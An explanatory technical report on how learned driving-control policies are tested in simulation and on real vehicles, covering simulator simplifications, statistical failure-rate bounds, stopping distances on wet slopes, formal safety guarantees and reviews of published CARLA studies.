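# Simulation and Field Testing of Learned Vehicle-Control Policies

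## Learned driving controllers and what a simulator leaves out

A learned vehicle-control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, throttle and brake commands. A training program adjusts the network by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning (RL), so engineers do not write its rules by hand. Training usually happens in a simulator because the errors include crashes. For many of these policies, the evidence of safety also comes from a simulator.

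Suppose an engineer trains a policy to keep a car in its lane at 80 km/h, and in a thousand simulated runs the car never touches a lane marking. The simulated road is dry, level and empty. The engineer then installs the policy in a real car, which comes over a crest in the rain and meets a stopped car halfway down the hill. The policy never had to stop for another car in simulation, and stopping is harder here because the road slopes downhill and the tyres grip less. *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a friction coefficient (the largest force a tyre can exert, divided by the load on it) of 0.8 for a dry road and 0.4 for a rainy one. The simulated runs are good evidence of lane keeping on a dry, level, empty road, but they didn't test rain, slopes or other traffic, so they don't show that the controller is safe in general.

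### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

RL treats driving as a loop. At each time step the policy receives a state, a set of numbers describing the situation, and returns an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. For the lane keeper, the state might hold the car's speed, its distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane and the curvature of the road ahead. The action is a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. The reward might be one point for each step near the centre at the right speed, with a small deduction for jerky steering and a large one for leaving the lane. An episode is one run, from a starting position until the car reaches the end of the road, leaves the lane or runs out of time. The training program runs many episodes and adjusts the network to favour actions that led to more reward than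 expected.

What the program tries to maximise is the expected discounted return,

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The E matters most here. It stands for an average over the episodes that the simulator generates, so a condition that never occurs in the simulator has no weight in the average at all.

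Folkers, Rick and Büskens (2019), in *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in simulation to drive around a car park. The state consisted of seven numbers (the relative position and orientation of a target, the current and desired speeds, and the steering angle) and a coarse grid marking obstacles and drivable ground. Ten times per simulated second, the policy chose an acceleration and a rate of turning the wheels. An episode ended when the car reached the target, hit something, left the drivable area, exceeded 12 km/h or used up 250 steps (25 seconds). The reward at first favoured approaching and reaching the target, and later also favoured a suitable speed and small steering angles. Training took at most 350 rounds of 16,384 steps, which is about 160 hours of simulated driving, and finished in under 15 hours of real time.

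A policy can react only to what its state contains. If a lane-keeping policy's state has no entry for other cars, the policy cannot respond to a stopped car, however long it trains. If the state has such an entry but no other cars appeared in training, no reward depended on that entry, so the policy's response when a car does appear is unpredictable.

### Control policies and driving policies

Whether an empty road is a fair test of a policy depends on the policy's job. Automated vehicles often divide the work between a planner, which chooses a path and speed, and a controller, which operates the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow them. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) describes planners that typically run five to ten times a second and controllers that run about a hundred times a second. Avoiding obstacles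 is one of the planner's main tasks, while the controller usually ignores obstacles completely and relies on the planned path being safe within some margin.

A control policy follows a given path or speed, while a driving policy also decides how to respond to other road users. An empty road is a reasonable first test for a control policy, because responding to other cars is outside its task and their presence would only make it harder to measure how well the vehicle tracks its path. Testing a driving policy on an empty road leaves out most of its task.

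This justifies leaving out traffic, but not grip or gradient, which the controller has to handle. Polack and colleagues also warn that a planner using too simple a model of the car can request a path the car physically cannot follow, a mistake the controller cannot correct. On the wet hill, a pure control policy is not responsible for noticing the stopped car, but it is at fault if the planner requests a feasible stop and the policy brakes as though the road were dry and flat.

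Many policies fall between tracking a path and driving in traffic. The car-park policy steers around obstacles, but Folkers and colleagues assume that every other vehicle is stationary. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) describe systems that split the two tasks between layers. The upper layer selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the lower layer turns it into steering and braking.

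### What the simulator computes

A driving simulator repeatedly computes how the vehicle and its tyres respond to a command, how the road affects them, what the sensors output, and what other road users do. Designers simplify all four, largely to save computing time or modelling work, and each simplification also removes some way for the policy to fail in simulation.

**Vehicle and tyres.** The common shortcut is the kinematic single-track model, or bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one wheel on the car's centreline. In the version that Folkers and colleagues use, the motion of the car comes down to

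dx/dt = v cos ρ,  dy/dt = v sin ρ,  dρ/dt = (v/L) tan β,  dv/dt = a

where x and y give the position, v the speed, ρ the heading, β the angle of the front wheels, L the distance between the axles and a the commanded acceleration. Friction, mass and slope appear nowhere. The car goes exactly where its wheels point and slows down exactly as much as the policy asks. It cannot skid, because the equations have no term for skidding.

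This does little harm at parking speeds, which is how Folkers and colleagues justify the model. According to Polack and colleagues, the model holds only while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration of gravity. On a bend of radius R, that means a speed below √(0.5μgR). For a radius of 50 metres, the limit is about 50 km/h when μ is 0.8 and about 36 km/h when μ is 0.4, but the simulated car will take the same bend at 90 km/h.

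People accept simplified vehicle models because they are faster to compute. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, cite the simulators Waymax and GPUDrive, which run hundreds of traffic scenes at once on a graphics processor by using vehicle models without tyre forces, suspension or friction that depends on the road. They consider this valid when the policy mostly has to follow a map. Their own simulator, SceneFactory, has a jointed car body with suspension at each corner, but it also doesn't model sideways tyre forces and uses an added damping force instead.

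Such gaps are a bigger problem for RL than for a hand-written controller, because RL training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, even if it wouldn't work on a real vehicle. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) lists simplified tyres, constant friction and idealised actuators (brakes and steering that respond better than real ones) among the usual assumptions, and warns that a policy tuned on them may exploit a stability that the real vehicle lacks.

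**Road surface and gradient.** Simulated roads are usually flat and smooth, with the same grip everywhere. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, and the review by Delavari and colleagues covers around a hundred papers that use it for RL. According to CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11, the weather settings change the colour camera's image but don't affect the vehicle physics or the other sensors. Tyre friction is a separate setting, and users have to add slippery patches by hand with what the CARLA documentation calls a friction trigger. A policy can therefore pass a test labelled "hard rain" with the same tyre grip it would have in dry weather.

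Developers have been adding what simulators leave out piece by piece. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) gave the roads of one town a camber, potholes and speed bumps that act on the vehicle. *EViDS* (2026) connects CARLA to CarSim, a vehicle-dynamics program, and looks up the friction and height of the road where the tyres touch it. SceneFactory, by Zhu and colleagues, calculates friction from the type of surface and the depth of water on it, which none of the nine simulators they compared it with does. But it also flattens every road to a single height, gives each simulated world one friction value throughout, and leaves out parked vehicles. It could therefore reproduce the rain in the opening case, but not the hill or the car parked on it.

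Simulators built from recordings of real roads look far more lifelike, but *Physics-Aware 3D Gaussian Editing for Driving Scene Generation* (2026) notes that most work on them neglects how a rough surface moves the car, including the vertical motion that shakes its sensors.

**Sensors.** The simplest approach is not to simulate sensors. CARLA can give a policy the exact position of everything in the simulation, as Delavari and colleagues describe. A lane keeper trained this way receives its distance from the lane centre without error or delay, whereas a real car has to estimate that distance from camera images that may show glare or worn paint. SceneFactory also gives the policy the water depth and surface type, which few drivers would know.

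Simulating the sensors brings back some of the difficulty, but not always realistically. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) found that heavy rain in CARLA 0.9.14 appeared as thick dark-grey streaks, while the streaks in a photograph of real rain were thin and pale. The paper rebuilt the effect. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is also affected by the water that tyres throw up, and *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) had to model that spray separately.

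**Other road users.** The most drastic simplification is to leave them out. The next simplest option is log replay, in which surrounding cars repeat the paths that real cars took on a recorded drive. *Driving is a Game* (2025) calls such traffic non-reactive because the other cars do not respond if the ego vehicle (the one under test) departs from what the recorded driver did. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the car behind may drive into it, and if it pushes into a gap, no car will adjust to let it in or keep it out.

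Reactive traffic commonly runs on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. These cars brake for the ego vehicle but stay on the centreline of their lane, so they never swerve or cut in. Some simulators also offer traffic learned from human driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists recorded, rule-based and learned traffic for Waymax, and rule-based traffic for CARLA. A single test can also mix recorded and reactive traffic. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the cars react to the ego vehicle while the pedestrians follow their recorded paths.

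*DriveZero* (2026) adds sudden braking by the car ahead because its recordings seldom showed it. Each car just ahead of the ego at the start has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate. Each candidate then has a 5% chance, five times a second, of braking to a halt at up to 10 m/s². That maximum is more than tyres can achieve on a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, which is about 7.8 m/s². Simulators often exempt background cars from physics in this way. CARLA (2020), for example, introduced a mode that switches off vehicle physics for traffic far from the ego and moves those cars by teleportation.

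### Two ways for a good record to mislead

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which a system is meant to drive. The test distribution is the set of conditions that test runs are drawn from and how often each occurs. The lane keeper's ODD might be rural roads in any weather except snow, but its thousand test runs were all on one dry, level, empty road. Another thousand runs there would reduce the uncertainty about its performance on that road but would not show how it performs in the rest of the ODD.

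The sim-to-real gap is a different problem. It is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on a real vehicle, and it can make a test misleading even when the test includes the right conditions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two results of this gap. A simulator that is easier than reality produces false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road never appear. Faults in the simulator produce false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that no real car would have. CARLA's dark rain streaks might cause false alarms for a policy that steers by camera.

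Closing the gap would not fix a poor test distribution. A flawless simulation of an empty road still has no stopped car in it.

The standard remedy for the gap is domain randomisation. During training, engineers vary simulator settings such as friction, delay and sensor noise so that the policy learns to tolerate a range of conditions, which they hope will include those of the real vehicle. In SceneFactory, for example, they can give each simulated world its own surface and water depth. The method can vary only what the simulator represents. The single-track model above has no friction coefficient to randomise, and a flattened road has no gradient. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that robustness to such changes does not itself establish that the simulation corresponds to reality.

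### The ladder of claims

"The controller works" can mean any of the following, and each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

1. The policy tracks a path in this simulator, under the conditions tested.
2. It still tracks the path in simulation when friction, gradient, delay and sensor noise vary.
3. It copes with other road users in simulation.
4. It tracks a path on a real vehicle, at a closed site, under stated conditions.
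5. It copes with real road users in the part of its ODD where somebody has tested it.
6. It is safe on public roads throughout its ODD.

The order of the rungs is approximate. A control policy doesn't need the third rung, though the complete vehicle does. A test with a real car is also not automatically stronger evidence than a simulated one, since a test on an empty, dry proving ground has real tyres but no traffic or rain. Some tests combine the two. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, a real vehicle drives among simulated cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask whether the real parts of a test are the ones the claim depends on, rather than assuming that more physical parts make stronger evidence. The lane keeper's thousand runs put it on the first rung. The following sections assess which rung each kind of evidence reaches, from calculation to the records of driverless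 vehicles in service.

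## What calculation shows about untested conditions

An engineer can work out a good deal about untested conditions on paper. The lane keeper from the opening example completed a thousand runs without a failure on a dry, level, empty road. The first step is to calculate how low a failure rate those runs can establish.

### The failure rate behind a clean record

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.03% for 10,000.

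*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity that matters for safety as the probability that a vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational design domain, with each scenario as frequent as it is in actual operation. Unlike the failure rate on the test distribution, this probability includes scenarios that the tests left out.

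Let q be the share of real driving that lies outside the tested conditions. In the worst case the policy fails every time it gets there, so

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 10,000 clean runs and q = 1%, the bound is about 1.03%, and almost all of it comes from the untested 1%. A million clean runs on the same road would take a hundred times as much computing and lower the bound only to 1.0003%. No number of runs on that road can lower it below 1%.

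A much smaller number of runs in the missing conditions would help far more. If the engineer makes 300 runs there and none fails, the failure rate in those conditions is at most about 1%, and the overall bound drops to about 0.04%. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%, because either could be wrong. Domain randomisation can shrink q in the same way for any condition the simulator represents.

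In the worst case, a lane keeper fails on every wet bend. Nobody expects that, but justifying a lower failure rate requires some evidence about wet bends. The value of q must also be estimated, which is hardest for conditions that nobody has thought of.

The 300 extra runs also have to reflect how often each of the missing conditions occurs. Testers often choose difficult scenarios and stop when they have covered every category on their list. Zhao and colleagues point out that such coverage doesn't give a failure rate, because it ignores how common each scenario is. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many faults like that and barely improve the vehicle's safety.

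Another weakness of the calculation is that it assumes runs are independent. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic and every run starts from the same position, all the runs are identical, and a thousand provide no more evidence than one. The problem is subtler on real roads, where weather and traffic persist from one minute to the next.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as a monitor that allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre, and the claim that it gets at most 1% of them wrong. They compute the lowest confidence in that claim consistent with the software's operating record and a few stated beliefs about the software. If the decisions are independent, this confidence rises as the error-free record grows. If the assessor has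 some doubt about independence, it rises at first and then falls, eventually towards zero, because a long stretch of easy conditions can produce a long error-free record even when the software is worse than claimed. The results apply only between significant software updates, so an engineer who retrains a policy cannot simply carry over its old record.

The same arithmetic appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard sets the failure-free test distance at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous events, where α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle that exceeds that rate. With α = 0.05, −ln(α) is about 3, which gives the 3/n rule. The paper adds that the result is justified only if the tests sufficiently cover the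 relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

### How many miles would be enough

In the best-known use of the rule, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive for the driving alone to demonstrate their safety. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, compared the vehicles with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

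| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

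The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to drive the three distances for deaths. If the vehicles were only 5% better than people, the last of these distances would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety this way before releasing their vehicles, at least for deaths and injuries, and would need other methods as well.

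In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) agree that demonstrating safety through road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. But they show that what the developer knows before the first test drive, which earlier analyses ignored, can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. That condition is harder to meet for a learned policy because it has no hand-written rules to review, and much of the prior evidence is likely to be the simulation results whose value is in question.

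In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor defends a more modest use of the calculation. The calculation assumes that nothing changes, so every mile driven is relevant to every future mile. A safety claim that lacks enough evidence even under that generous assumption is certainly too optimistic.

The fleets have also grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in the table. But it drove those miles while operating the service, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof before release. The 275 million also assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in federal crash data for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and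 another car then hit the rider. The data include crashes involving a Waymo regardless of who was at fault. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Fleets can easily drive the distances needed to study more common events. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to find a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes, although human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. But the miles support claims only about the conditions in which the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that Waymo itself notes that it hardly ever snows where it operates. Snow would therefore belong to q for a claim about driving in every American state.

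### Stopping on a slippery hill

The statistical bound treats untested conditions as a blank. For braking, simple mechanics can fill in part of it. On a road that descends at an angle θ, a car of mass m presses on the surface with a force of mg cos θ, so its tyres can hold it back with at most μmg cos θ. Gravity meanwhile pulls it downhill with mg sin θ. Subtracting the second force from the first and dividing by the mass gives the greatest possible deceleration, g(μ cos θ − sin θ). From a speed v, the shortest stopping distance is therefore

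d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

The mass cancels out. The table gives the formula's results for a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes as hard as its tyres allow when a stopped car is 20 m ahead.

| Friction coefficient μ | Road | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry) | Level | 12 m | Stops with almost 8 m to spare |
| 0.8 (dry) | 10% descent | 14 m | Stops with about 6 m to spare |
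| 0.4 (rain) | Level | 25 m | Hits at about 22 km/h |
| 0.4 (rain) | 10% descent | 33 m | Hits at about 31 km/h |
| 0.2 (slippery winter road) | Level | 49 m | Hits at about 39 km/h |
| 0.2 (slippery winter road) | 10% descent | 99 m | Hits at about 45 km/h |

The effect of a slope depends on grip. A 10% descent adds less than 2 m to the stopping distance on a dry road but doubles it at μ = 0.2. At μ = 0.1 the denominator is zero, and the car doesn't slow down at all. A team that tests hills only in dry weather and slippery surfaces only on level ground would see neither effect.

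These distances are also optimistic, because they start from the moment the brakes act fully. Half a second of delay adds 7 m and uses up nearly all the spare distance on the dry, level road. Bends make matters worse. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that any grip a car uses for turning is unavailable for braking. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car at 50 km/h needs about 3.86 m/s² of sideways acceleration. In rain, at μ = 0.4, its tyres can supply 3.92 m/s² in total, which leaves only about 0.7 m/s² for braking. (The two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the remainder is more than the simple difference.)

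Suppose a team trains a policy at μ = 0.8, and it learns to start braking 20 m before any point where it has to stop. The team could test it under four conditions. On a dry, empty road, it stops in time. On a slippery, empty road, it slides 29 m past the stopping point but hits nothing, so the collision count stays at zero. On a dry road with a stopped car ahead, it stops with almost 8 m to spare. It crashes only on a slippery road with a stopped car ahead.

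Each omission therefore hides the effect of the other. A team that adds slippery surfaces to a simulator without traffic will see no collisions, and neither will a team that adds traffic to a simulator with only dry roads. Either team might reasonably conclude that the condition it added makes no difference. Measuring where the car stops would expose this error even on an empty road, and it is a better test of a control policy than checking whether the car hits anything.

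### How far a simulator's errors can spread

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is a reinforcement learning theorem about simulator errors. It compares a policy's value (its expected discounted return) in the simulator with its value in reality.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that the value can be at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the simulator's error at each step, measured as total variation: the largest difference between the probability that the simulator assigns to any event at the next step and the event's real probability. If the simulator has the right rewards, then

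|value in simulator − value in reality| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the highest possible value is 100 and the bound is 99. A policy that scores 100 in a simulator with a 1% error could score 1 on the road without violating this guarantee.

The term is squared because the number of steps affects both how many errors the simulator can make and how much reward each error can lose. With γ = 0.99, roughly 100 steps account for most of the total reward. The simulator can be wrong at each of them, and each error can lose the policy up to 100 steps' worth of later reward. At ten decisions a second, the rate of the car-park policy in the previous section, 100 steps is only ten seconds of driving.

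The bound is pessimistic, partly because the usual proof overcounts errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced by the simulator at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200. But the second error can only affect the 99% that was still right after the first, so after 100 steps at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the probability is still in the right place. Lobel and Parr use this to derive a smaller bound, which for the same numbers is about 49.7 out of 100.

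Lobel and Parr prove with an example that no general bound can be smaller. In one world, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other world is the same except that, at each step, the agent has a 1% chance of entering a state where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. In driving, this would be a crash that the simulator leaves out. They also show that when a policy is trained in the simulator, the best policy there can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the bound, which brings the possible loss back to about 99.5.

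Most simulator errors are far less harmful than a missing crash, because a policy can observe and correct their effects. Suppose the simulator underestimates how far the car drifts sideways by 1 cm per step. A car following a fixed list of steering commands would be a metre off course after 100 steps. A policy that observes its position and removes a fifth of the offset at each step would settle at 5 cm. Such feedback often lets a controller work well on a real vehicle despite a crude simulator. The lemma must hold for every possible policy and every possible error, so it does not account for these corrections.

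Total variation also ignores how far apart a vehicle's simulated and real positions are. If a deterministic simulator puts the car at 10.00 m and the real car arrives at 10.01 m, the two predictions do not overlap at all. The error ε is then 1, as large as if the real car had left the road, and the bound guarantees nothing. A small error per step is therefore not, by itself, a reason to trust the simulated score, although a bound this weak does not predict that the policy will fail.

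However, feedback can correct an error only while the policy can still adjust the car's motion enough. On the slippery road, the policy may detect at once that the car is slowing too little, but the brakes are already at the limit of the tyres' grip. If there is no car ahead, it can keep braking and stop late, but if a stopped car is 20 m away, the same error ends in a collision, and no later action can recover the lost reward. This second case is much closer to Lobel and Parr's worst case.

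### What a formal guarantee assumes

Some researchers prove that a controller is safe instead of relying on test runs. One common method uses a barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The designer shows that some available action always keeps h from falling below zero. A safety filter then checks each command from the learned policy and changes any that would let h fall below zero. Because the proof covers the filter, the designer doesn't need to understand how the policy's network chooses commands.

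For the stopped car on a level road, a natural choice is h = d − v²/(2μg), the distance to the car minus the distance needed to stop. The filter calculates how fast h will change using a vehicle model that includes μ. With μ set to 0.8, the most permissive version of the filter lets the policy drive at 50 km/h until the stopped car is 12 m away, then brakes fully. If the real value is 0.2, the vehicle hits the stopped car at about 43 km/h. The filter's safety proof is correct, but it assumes a road with more grip than this one.

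Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead. It computes every state the vehicle could reach within a given time and checks that none of them is a collision. For a learned controller, it must also compute a set that contains every command the network could issue during that time. The calculation can allow for uncertain friction, wind or delay, but only within limits the designer sets in advance. Both methods also normally assume that measured positions and speeds are correct, or wrong by no more than a stated amount.

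The obvious remedy is to assume the worst about friction, and Koopman and colleagues calculated what that would cost. They studied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of provable driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye had in use in their test fleet. For a car following another, the rule requires a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the least deceleration it can count on. The car in front has speed u and can brake at up to B. With both cars at 90 km/h and a response time of half a second, the paper's table of safe gaps, which includes a correction to this rule, runs from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car can brake. A car that always kept the largest gap would satisfy the proof, but few people would want to drive behind it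 or ride in it.

Assuming low grip isn't always cautious. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the friction under the vehicle ahead. If the estimate is too low, the car overestimates the other vehicle's stopping distance and follows too closely. The safe assumption is low grip for the following car and high grip for the one ahead, even on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe how such a difference can occur, with the lead car braking in a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

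They also list events that would break the assumptions behind the RSS guarantee. A flash freeze or a spilled load of slime eels might suddenly change the friction, a car might cut in too close, or the brakes might overheat. They also found a gap in the original formula, which compared only where the two cars would come to rest. If the car behind has better brakes, it can hit the one in front while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back.

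They propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving safety within each for a limited range of friction and braking ability. The car could then keep short gaps in good conditions and long ones on ice. But each proof holds only while the car has correctly identified which part of the ODD it is in, which Koopman and colleagues treat as a matter of probability.

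## What published studies test, and why traffic is often missing

A policy that passed its tests can still crash on the road because of the grip, the gradient or a stopped car. Literature reviews give some idea of how often published tests include these factors.

### A hundred papers on one simulator

Delavari and colleagues examined around 100 peer-reviewed papers that train or test RL driving policies in the CARLA simulator. They drew the papers from IEEE and ACM, two major publishers of engineering and computing research, and included only single-agent studies, in which one vehicle learns and any other cars on the road do not. Because of these limits, the review's findings may not hold for RL driving research as a whole.

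CARLA has ten official towns, but most of the studies use only a few, particularly Town01 and Town02, which have simple urban layouts. Fewer use the roundabouts of Town03 or the multi-lane roads of Town04 to Town06. Delavari and colleagues attribute this partly to which maps were available in the past and partly to a preference for simpler settings.

Two studies by Pérez-Gil and colleagues used predefined routes in Town01 with no obstacles. Another study held the throttle constant, so its policy could steer but not slow down.

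Many other papers do include traffic. One put 30 vehicles and 50 pedestrians into Town02, and several used 100 vehicles or more in Town03. A study of a T-junction raised the density in steps, up to 450 vehicles and pedestrians. Another hid a pedestrian behind a parked van. In some research, dealing with other vehicles is the task itself. *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* covers changing lanes, merging from a ramp and driving in platoons (groups of vehicles that coordinate their movements). It is hard to say how many RL studies leave traffic out, because Delavari and colleagues sort their papers by map and driving task, not by whether other vehicles were present.

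Studies that vary road friction or gradient are even harder to count. Neither Delavari and colleagues nor the other review of driving studies described below has a category for either, so the share of such studies is unknown. Several of the papers vary the weather, and one trains in clear conditions and tests in heavy rain. But CARLA's weather settings don't affect the tyres' grip, so heavy rain in these papers doesn't necessarily mean a slippery road.

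The finding on physical testing is clearer, though it lacks an exact figure. The overwhelming majority of the studies test only in simulation, and several leave tests on real vehicles to future work. According to Delavari and colleagues, even projects that had mapped a campus or built a golf-cart prototype had not yet collected any real sensor data.

### Counting the real vehicles

*Proximal Policy Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Kusuma, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies from 2021 to 2025 that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular RL algorithm that limits how much each round of training can change the policy. All 26 tested their policies only in simulation, half of them in CARLA. The review drew these studies from 108 records found in a July 2025 search of three databases, after excluding duplicates, papers that could not be obtained and papers that did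 not meet its criteria.

None of the 26 studies reported a real-vehicle test, but the sample is small and unusual. The search covered only papers that mentioned imitation learning (training a policy to copy expert driving) as well as RL, and one person extracted all the data. Even if the 26 were a random sample of RL driving studies, the true share with real-vehicle tests could be as high as about 11%, based on the calculation behind the 3/n rule.

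*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveys only work with some real-world success and grades each result from level 0 (simulation only) to level 5 (a commercial product). It discusses two examples involving full-size passenger vehicles. Kendall and colleagues trained a policy to follow a lane, rewarding it for the progress it made before the safety driver stepped in. Jang and colleagues put a cruise-control policy on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic flow, and kept its commands within hand-set limits.

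The same survey describes companies that already use RL in the controllers of their four-legged robots for work such as industrial inspection, so the method can work outside simulation. Tang and colleagues attribute the smaller number of real-world successes in urban driving to its strict demands for robust perception and control.

### Why researchers leave other vehicles out

Traffic is often missing from published studies partly because of how the field divides its work. Tang and colleagues describe a split in robotics between locomotion, the skill of moving, and navigation, the skill of choosing where to go without hitting anything. Navigation researchers typically assume that the locomotion works. Path tracking for cars plays a similar role to locomotion, so researchers who study it can leave the handling of other vehicles to others.

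Computing time is another reason studies leave out traffic. Eight of the 26 studies that Kusuma and colleagues reviewed reported their training time, which ranged from 100 to more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a single policy. Because RL training depends on chance, careful researchers repeat it from different random starting points. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports lane-keeping results over ten of them. At those rates, ten repeats would take from 1,000 to more than 10,000 processor-hours. These figures don't show how much computing time traffic adds, but every simulated car and camera adds some. The experiments in the next section measured how much time training without obstacles saves, and how many collisions it adds later.

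Realistic traffic is also difficult to simulate. Cars that replay a recorded drive do not react to the ego vehicle. CARLA's own traffic does react, but Delavari and colleagues criticize it as too uniform and too well behaved. Policies trained in such traffic rarely encounter a reckless driver or a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking. Some studies also ignore turn indicators and brake lights, which human drivers routinely use to predict what a car will do next. A researcher might reasonably leave traffic out rather than include misleading traffic, as long as the paper makes no claims about how the policy handles it.

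Empty roads also make results easier to compare, because they remove one source of variation. The studies that Kusuma and colleagues reviewed used versions of CARLA from 0.9.10 to 0.9.14, and they differed in maps, weather and traffic density. But researchers can also keep the traffic the same across tests, which weakens this reason for leaving it out. CARLA has standard benchmarks, such as NoCrash and the CARLA Leaderboard, that give every policy the same test, and NoCrash has a version with dense traffic.

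Finally, crashes are expensive. *Reduced Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (2025) lists the costs of vehicles, test tracks, sensors and computers. It also notes that laws and ethics forbid some experiments that could endanger people, such as checking whether a car will recognise a pedestrian and brake. Drone researchers are cautious for similar reasons. Tang and colleagues found that most tests of learned flight control took place indoors, with no obstacles.

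This is a good reason for an empty proving ground, but it doesn't explain an empty simulator, where a crash costs nothing.

### When an empty road is the right test

Leaving traffic out of a test is often sound because it makes steering errors easier to identify. If a lane-keeping policy drifts 40 cm from the centre of its lane on an empty road, that is a steering error. With a lorry alongside, the same drift might be a sensible way to leave more room, and the researcher would have to work out whether it was that or an error.

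Delavari and colleagues describe several studies that simplify the task for similar reasons. Zhang and Nakamoto used a minimal map to compare reward functions without distractions. Cheng and colleagues reversed the constant-throttle study by fixing the steering and letting the policy control only the throttle and brake while driving behind a single car. Each set-up can be better suited to its study's question than a busy city street.

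Combining a policy that steers well on an empty road with one that brakes well on a straight road does not ensure that a car can brake on a bend. Steering and braking use the same tire grip there, so they must also be tested together.

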